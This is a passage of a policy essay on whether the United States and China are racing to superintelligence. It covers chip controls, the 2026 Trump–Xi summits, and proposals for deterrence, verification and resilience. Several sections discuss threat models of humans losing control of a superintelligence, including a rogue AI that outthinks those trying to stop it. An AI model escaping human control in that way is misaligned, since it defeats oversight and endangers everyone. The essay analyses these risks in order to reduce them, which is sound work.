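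The spending doesn't look like a state race to superintelligence either. Private investors pay for most of the largest models. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to apply AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' computers and data. Earlier that year the government's cost-cutting office had targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, and according to Rendall and colleagues they included most of the federal staff working on AI. A government rushing to build AGI would have been more likely to exempt them.

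Chip policy is the most revealing evidence, because Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared the following month, key officials grew more concerned about AGI, and policy circles in Washington took up the idea that it might come soon and suddenly and give whoever built it lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reported that senior Biden officials had said bluntly in private that they wanted to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch". Biden's chip policy is the closest that an American administration has come to acting on the whole argument for a race.

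Trump kept the language of a race but loosened the export controls on chips. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Nvidia had argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. These arguments are sensible for someone who wants to lead the world market, but make little sense for someone who thinks a rival with enough chips could take over the world in a few years. Rendall and colleagues cite the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

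On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using to break into computers. That is a serious reason to tighten controls, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

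Washington's reactions to Chinese progress are harder to interpret than they look. Sacks said R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, so the model can't have caused the decision, though it gave officials a better argument for what they already wanted to do.

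### What China has said and done

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. China's official plans since then have mostly been about using AI. The "AI+" initiative of August 2025, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer points out that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to support the economy and cope with an ageing population.

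China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits the government to very little. The only commitment is to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Language may explain part of the difference between American and Chinese views of AGI. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests software with many uses more than a machine that rivals the human mind. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

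Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step she considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but Washington hasn't pooled its computing power either, so by this test neither state is racing. The test also misses governments that leave the racing to private companies and help them with cheap power, loans and friendly regulators.

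China's response to the offer of H200s is stronger evidence. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and wanted it first, should buy every good chip it could get. Beijing instead seems willing to accept slower progress now for independence from American suppliers later. That choice would suit a state that expects a long competition over many technologies.

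Chinese companies have been more ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treats AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the goal. In the first stage AI learns to reason from human knowledge, in the next it uses tools to act in the world, and in the last it improves itself and surpasses people. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

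To show how small these efforts are, Liu compares the roughly $2 billion that the developer Zhipu AI raised privately and in its IPO with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Alibaba would have been a fairer comparison than a start-up. Its budget is not small, but it is still far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argues that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

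Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. He may be sincere, since the Chinese Communist Party has reason to dislike a technology it can't control. But the call also serves China's interests, because the country that is behind gains most if everyone slows down. His statements are therefore weaker evidence about whether China is racing than the missing chip orders are.

### Who built the story of a race

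Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the race narrative. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of AGI. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions and competition between companies for scarce researchers.

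In a later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. He argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reasoning from the same work: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He found the stronger forms of the story almost only in the West. In his view, there is a race to AGI, but it is mostly between American companies.

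*When the chips are down*, which he wrote in 2026 with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the story. Liu's article is largely based on that paper and gives many examples:

- In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One of the officials came to regard the warning as a sales pitch.
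- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting facial recognition and similar innovations would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal it submitted for the Action Plan, including looser copyright rules for training data.

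Defence contractors had similar incentives, and people who worried about catastrophic risk also spread the story. Liu names Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded several of the research groups behind Biden's chip controls. She also discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

These examples show that the story is useful to the people who tell it. That is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the story is false. Companies have also used it to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, both in order to beat China. So the claim that a measure is necessary to win the race is very weak evidence that the measure would help.

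Only Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China bears on premise 6, and there are several reasons to doubt it. China's public plans would look much the same if it had a secret programme, because no government announces one. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in finance for AI. If Xi made superintelligence his top priority, he could also quickly turn Chinese companies into a national project, because Alibaba and DeepSeek already have the researchers and much of the infrastructure.

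None of this is strong evidence of a race today. A government could issue a travel warning because it fears the loss of ordinary commercial secrets or the arrest of its executives. The bank's money is for the AI industry in general. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers still publish the weights of some of their best models, including Kimi K3 in July 2026. Publishing weights can help a company that is behind win users and undercut the leader's prices, but a state that thought the next model might decide who rules the world would be very unlikely to allow it.

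Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are racing. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, is subtitled "The race that isn't one". Much of the disagreement disappears once the goal of the race is specified. The two states are competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI, and American companies are racing toward superintelligence with their government's encouragement. A Chinese state race to superintelligence is possible, but most of Beijing's conduct up to December 2026 can be explained without one.

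### How belief in a race can start one

This could change without anyone in either government wanting it to. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is determined to reach superintelligence first. In the earlier stag hunt, a state did best to hold back only if it was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would too. Washington is 70 per cent confident, which is just enough.

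Suppose Washington now cuts off chip sales for a limited reason, such as preventing cyberattacks, and Beijing responds by investing heavily in its own chips. Beijing would do this 95 per cent of the time if it were determined to race, but also 90 per cent of the time if it were not, because it has lost its supplier. The response is therefore almost no evidence of intent. By Bayes' rule, Washington should raise its estimate of the chance that Beijing is determined to race only from 30 to 31 per cent, so restraint is still the better choice.

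Washington may overlook how its own chip controls pushed China to build up its chip industry. If it assumes that a China with no plan to race would have done so only 30 per cent of the time, its estimate of the chance that China is racing jumps to 58 per cent, and it launches a crash programme. Beijing sees the programme, concludes that the chip controls were about superintelligence all along, and starts its own. Washington now has real evidence of a Chinese race and can say that it was right from the start. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because officials know that their own motives were limited and expect others to see it.

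Parts of this cycle are already visible. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a 2026 commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná writes that American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. A Chinese state magazine has an interest in blaming the restrictions, but American analysts describe much the same process. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls it a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the American approach risks provoking a conflict and ruining the chance of a global framework for AI safety.

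Belief in a race also weakens people in each country who argue for safety or cooperation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists on a panel about international cooperation. Officials in each country then hear less from the people who could tell them that the other country is not racing.

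The belief that a rival is racing can be self-fulfilling, but only up to a point. Beijing has heard American talk of a race since at least 2018 and has so far responded mainly with chip subsidies and plans for adopting AI. Actions seem to matter more than slogans, and the H200 chip sales may have reassured Beijing a little, whatever their other effects. The belief that a rival is holding back can also be self-fulfilling.

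### Racing a rival who had given up

The American atomic bomb programme is the clearest case of a state racing a rival that was barely competing. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following summer physicists in several countries understood that it might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since Germany had some of the best nuclear physicists, a large chemical industry and a government that would have used the weapon.

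| Date | What the Allies knew or believed | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1939 | Germany has stopped uranium sales and may be working on a bomb | The army takes over uranium research |
| 1941 | British scientists conclude that a bomb is feasible during the war, and Washington expands its research | The army begins to doubt that a bomb will come in time |
| 1942 | American scientists fear that Germany is ahead, and the US Army starts the Manhattan Project | The army gives up control, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, approves only modest reactor research |
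| Early 1944 | British intelligence finds no sign of a large German programme, but the Americans are not convinced | Small groups work on experimental reactors |
| November 1944 | Captured papers in Strasbourg show that Germany has no bomb and no prospect of one | The same |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a bomb and drops two on Japan | Germany surrendered in May |

The two efforts diverged in 1942, when the Germans decided that a bomb could not affect the war and the Americans started building one. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The German project probably cost about a thousandth as much. Each side had misjudged the other. German physicists assumed they were ahead, and some of those interned by the British at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

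For most of the war the Allies knew very little about Germany's nuclear project, and they took the lack of news as a sign of secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later explained that without definite knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with full government support. This rule was prudent in 1942, but it meant the Allies could never treat a lack of news as evidence that Germany was not building a bomb.

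Starting the Manhattan Project was easier to justify than continuing it unchanged. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would get the bomb first would have made a crash programme a sensible precaution. By the end of 1944 that reason had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, but almost nobody else did. By then the project had factories and a budget, and the bomb had other uses, which were to end the war with Japan and possibly to counter Soviet influence. A programme that begins as a precaution against one rival can easily acquire other purposes before it is finished.

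Racing can also create a rival. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were sending similar warnings. Moscow restarted its research later that year and made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima. The Americans had adopted the secrecy because of Germany, which never built a bomb, but it helped to alert the Soviet Union, which later did.

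The comparison with AI is imperfect. Washington can test Chinese models itself, so it knows far more about Chinese abilities than the Allies knew about German ones. China is also only about half a year behind, much closer than Germany was, and it is not at war with the United States. The comparison is still useful for thinking about intentions, because in 1942 Washington inferred what Germany was trying to do from what its scientists were able to do. Anyone who argues that China must be racing to superintelligence because its companies build good models is making the same inference, though much more evidence is now available to check it.

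### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the September summit in Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The two governments' announcements, printed side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange in November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, which the Chinese announcement left out. Despite its American name, the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI in general.

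Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, but reported no major breakthroughs. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

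Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He had earlier taken a harder line on international rules, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The two positions are compatible if Washington will discuss safety with Beijing but will not let it write the rules.

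In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same account, Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Bessent described the most concrete result on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Xinhua account contains only the general statement about human control.

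Even in Bessent's version, the pledge is narrow. AsiaOne quotes him promising that "no major military operation" would begin without a human being involved. Neither "major" nor "involved" has an agreed meaning, so a person who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds could count as involved. The pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the development of superintelligence. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead.

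These talks are some evidence against the strongest version of premise 6. Two governments that each expected the winner to rule the loser would have little reason to trade methods for testing their best models, though so far the United States and China have only said that they expect to do so. An incident channel is weaker evidence, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. But the channel could interrupt the cycle of misreading described above. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American power company by accident, a quick and credible explanation from Beijing might keep Washington from treating the break-in as an attack.

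Neither government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI or to let the other inspect its data centres. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but these issues may have to wait because they still have to settle the tariff truce that runs out on 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and leave AI and chip controls for later.

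## Whether the dangers of a race give states reason to hold back

China and the United States can still decide against a race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should want the two states not to race. They work out what else would follow from two assumptions which that case needs. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the power to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper leaves open how near superintelligence is and how hard it would be to control.

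### Three dangers from two assumptions

If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, Chinese leaders have as strong a reason to stop the project as American leaders have to finish it. They would have to act early, because threats would no longer work once the system was finished. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might decide that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, through hacking or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which states that fell behind regularly used force.

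In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- China doesn't understand what is at stake. But then it isn't racing to superintelligence, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
- The United States hides its progress. Its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away.
- China expects to win. The race is then so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

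Spying makes the problem worse. The United States gains little by hurrying if China can steal its research and keep pace, but if theft fails, attacking the American project looks more attractive to China. Strict security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if people lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think this outcome is both more likely and more harmful if AI can give one state a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy the leader or intervene, so one state can gain a decisive advantage only if progress near the end is extremely fast. At that speed, methods that control one generation of AI may fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find better ones.

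The third danger is that the United States might lose its own democracy by winning a race meant to protect liberal democracy. Whoever controls the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would also leave legislators and the public no time to decide which orders the system should refuse.

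### Where a defender of racing can resist

Each danger needs something beyond the two assumptions.

| Danger | What else it needs | How a defender of racing can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals attack | They see the breakthrough coming and can stop it at a bearable cost | They may believe in the advantage enough to race, but not enough to attack a nuclear power |
| People lose control of the AI | Methods of control don't keep up with the AI | A large lead would leave time for safety, and AI could speed up safety research too |
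| The winner's institutions fail | A few people command the system without effective checks | The state could set up those checks before finishing the system |

The step to war is the easiest to resist, because attacking a nuclear power requires much more confidence than racing against one. Suppose a state loses 100 by coming second if the winner's advantage is decisive, and nothing if it isn't. A state that does nothing is sure to come second. Racing brings a certain loss of 5 but halves the chance of coming second. Attacking removes that chance but brings an expected loss of 40, because it could start a nuclear war. A state that sees a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage expects to lose 50 by doing nothing, 30 by racing and 40 by attacking. With these invented numbers, racing is its best choice whenever it puts the chance of a decisive advantage between 10 and 70 per cent.

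People seem to differ in how seriously they would consider steps that could destabilise a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises about a contest to reach AGI, in which participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered such steps.

A state can also become more confident that its rival will gain a decisive advantage as the rival gets closer to superintelligence. A Chinese government that sees a 30 per cent chance of a decisive American advantage today might see an 80 per cent chance once American models are visibly designing their successors, and would then prefer to attack. Rendall and colleagues agree that a preventive war would be most likely at that point, but they are otherwise doubtful that one would happen. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one, and that it is hard to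 imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Rendall and colleagues also describe ways a race could lead to war even if superintelligence gave no state a decisive advantage. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rival states may each expect to win a war. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war over it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject much of *The Manhattan Trap* and still have reason to worry about these dangers.

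The same article also warns that at most one state can win a race, and that the United States could be overtaken. China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so by racing, the United States could provoke the opponent most likely to beat it.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it does better to build. They answer that both states would prefer mutual restraint, which is true but doesn't mean the two can achieve it. To make holding back the better choice, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to below 10.

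But the example leaves out war. If building also carries more than an 11 per cent chance of provoking a war as bad as defeat, the United States does better to hold back, even without an agreement. Whether a race follows therefore depends on how rivals would react, which nobody can deduce from the two assumptions alone.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner thinks racing can reduce the risk of losing control. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, if the United States were far enough ahead, it could use part of its lead to make AI safe during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate a worldwide safety regime from a position of strength. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives this view some support, because when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead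 it is.

Racing doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead. Suppose China needs six months to reach the point where the United States is today. If both countries double their pace, China needs only three. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the United States has half as much time to spend on safety. It gains time only by speeding up more than China does, or by slowing China down. Export controls can slow China down without any American laboratory cutting its safety tests, so if the United States wants a longer lead, it has more reason to guard chips and model weights than to hurry.

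The leader must also be willing to use some of its lead to slow down. American companies have been ahead since 2023 and have continued at close to full speed. The clearest exception is Anthropic's 14-day wait with each new model, which uses up very little of a six-month lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. Washington would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

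A more modest argument for racing is that someone less careful will win if the United States holds back. Suppose a hurried Chinese project has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful American one has a 10 per cent chance. If the United States proceeds carefully and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk of catastrophe is 26 per cent. If it races and has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk falls only if the hurried American project's own risk is below 22 per cent. A hurried American project with a 25 per cent risk would raise the overall risk to 27.5 per cent, even though it would still be safer than the Chinese one.

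This argument therefore works only for a racer that stays quite careful, which is difficult in a close race, and that correctly identifies the less careful side. The problem gets worse with several developers because of what Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

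A careful state can reduce this danger without winning the race. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this knowledge helps less if the safe method is slow and the rival is in a hurry.

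An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents an extreme version of the case that fear of a rival drives states to race. It restates Tan's "suicide region" argument and concludes that trust and ordinary deterrence won't stop the race, so somebody must change the conditions that drive it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to disable any rival project that makes a bid for dominance. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep missile strikes as a last resort. A project that rivals are sure to wreck is a poor investment, so states should prefer to advance slowly and in view of each other.

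The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off, but the mechanism is different. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who stopped the project.

Critics have asked what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that develops its successors without human help. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that even this threshold is fuzzy. A state could automate its research gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could give only a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign spy service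 would usually know less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems to want to test that threshold. Small acts of sabotage could show a rival what will not be tolerated before anyone fires a missile. This works if the rival understands the message, but it might instead take the first sabotage as proof that it needs to speed up its work and conceal it.

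Commentators also disagree about whether states would have time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, warned that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate months to years. Ord's argument that each round of improvement takes some minimum time supports the longer estimate, although a state would still have to notice that the process had begun.

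*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work shouldn't want laboratories to aim for the highest level of security. Lower security, however, would make it harder to protect a lead from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories do become very secure, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

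In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND analyst, doubts that such a threat would be credible. He argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also try to finish building a superintelligence before the attack came, since the system could prevent the attack. Both sides would watch each other so nervously that a false alarm could start a war.

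Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the pursuit of superintelligence causes these tensions, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened government could think of sabotage without MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM will also prepare the attacks and train people to carry them out, which makes it easier to act on a mistake.

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is the leader:

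- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of success. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Some of those cases would be relatively harmless, since the United States might just move its work to better-protected sites. These are one person's guesses, but anyone who accepts them should hesitate to rely on a policy whose chance of a dangerous confrontation is up to two-thirds as large as its chance of success.

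### A limit that both sides can check

States could instead agree to stop. An open letter of March 2023, one of several moratorium proposals that Rendall and colleagues list, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The Statement is a single sentence and includes no method for checking whether a country keeps to the ban.

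Katzke and Futerman expect a ban on superintelligence projects to be easier to check than a general limit on military AI. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections reveal too little to prove compliance or so much that they endanger the inspected state. Inspections work best when forbidden activity looks different from permitted activity and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI does badly on both counts. A superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and no economy would depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

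The first part of that argument is less secure. Companies train their commercial models in the same huge data centres, and each model is a step toward the next, so an agreement would have to draw a line somewhere in that progression. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would also make a forbidden project harder to recognise.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made their plans with those difficulties in mind. They focus on chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. In their scheme, a country can prove that it followed the rules without showing its rival any secrets:

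1. Hardware in the country's data centre records each computation as a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The country later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. The commitment proves that these are the original data.
3. Software in the neutral centre checks whether the computation followed the rules, and releases only the result.

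Security features already in some of the best AI chips could produce these commitments, and so could special devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices in as little as several months of focused work, but nobody yet knows how long it would take to install them everywhere. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, and inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

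The table gives their judgement of which agreements states could verify.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A moratorium on superintelligence falls mainly under the third row. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a small, successful demonstration of the method, in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran code they had all inspected on data they kept private from one another. He warns, though, that existing chip security was built for commerce, and that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined attack by China or the United States.

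Other gaps would remain. Satellites and spies would have to find undeclared data centres. The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would need to cover or limit them too. And Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A verified limit can probably work for years, perhaps many, but it can't be relied on indefinitely.

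Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. But if a lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be at least 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman therefore go too far when they suggest that states would hardly need to enforce a ban. A government that comes to think superintelligence is safe and valuable has good reason to cheat, so a ban would need to make it fear being caught. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce such an agreement, which is more plausible than expecting the threat to keep the peace by itself.

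### Resilience without winning

Sabotage and verification both depend on influencing the rival, but the United States could begin Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy alone. The strategy aims to keep the country's long-term options open through resilience and military countermeasures, and is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

Mazarr gives more detail in a separate proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres, power grid and computer networks by hardening them, spreading them out and adding spare capacity. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate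 after a first strike, and a permanent threat to strike first would have undermined it.

Some of these measures would be worth taking out of self-interest, whatever a rival does. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the long term for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with failures can then come out ahead of one with slightly better models.

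Mazarr's plan suits the future he expects, in which superintelligence emerges unevenly through many small steps. It would help much less in an intelligence explosion that gave one state a huge lead within months. It also offers little protection against loss of control. Spare power lines and better-trained emergency services could limit the damage from a rogue AI of roughly human ability, but probably not from one that outthinks everyone trying to stop it. And since resilience doesn't slow a race, it gives researchers no extra time to prevent loss of control.

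The plans also conflict. MAIM needs data centres that rivals can see and damage, verification needs data centres that inspectors can enter, and resilience favours dispersed and well-protected ones. A rival might see American bunkers as defensive or as preparation for a sprint. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial compromise for armed forces, in which inspectors would check data centres built into shipping containers and the military could then move them to secret locations while monitoring continued.

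### Whether one or two decades is enough

The time available for each plan depends on the yearly chance that superintelligence arrives. The table gives the probability that it arrives before a measure is ready, assuming the yearly chance stays constant. Only the five-year preparation time comes from Harack and colleagues; the others are illustrative.

| Measure | Preparation | Median of 5 years | Median of 10 years | Median of 20 years |
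|---|---|---|---|---|
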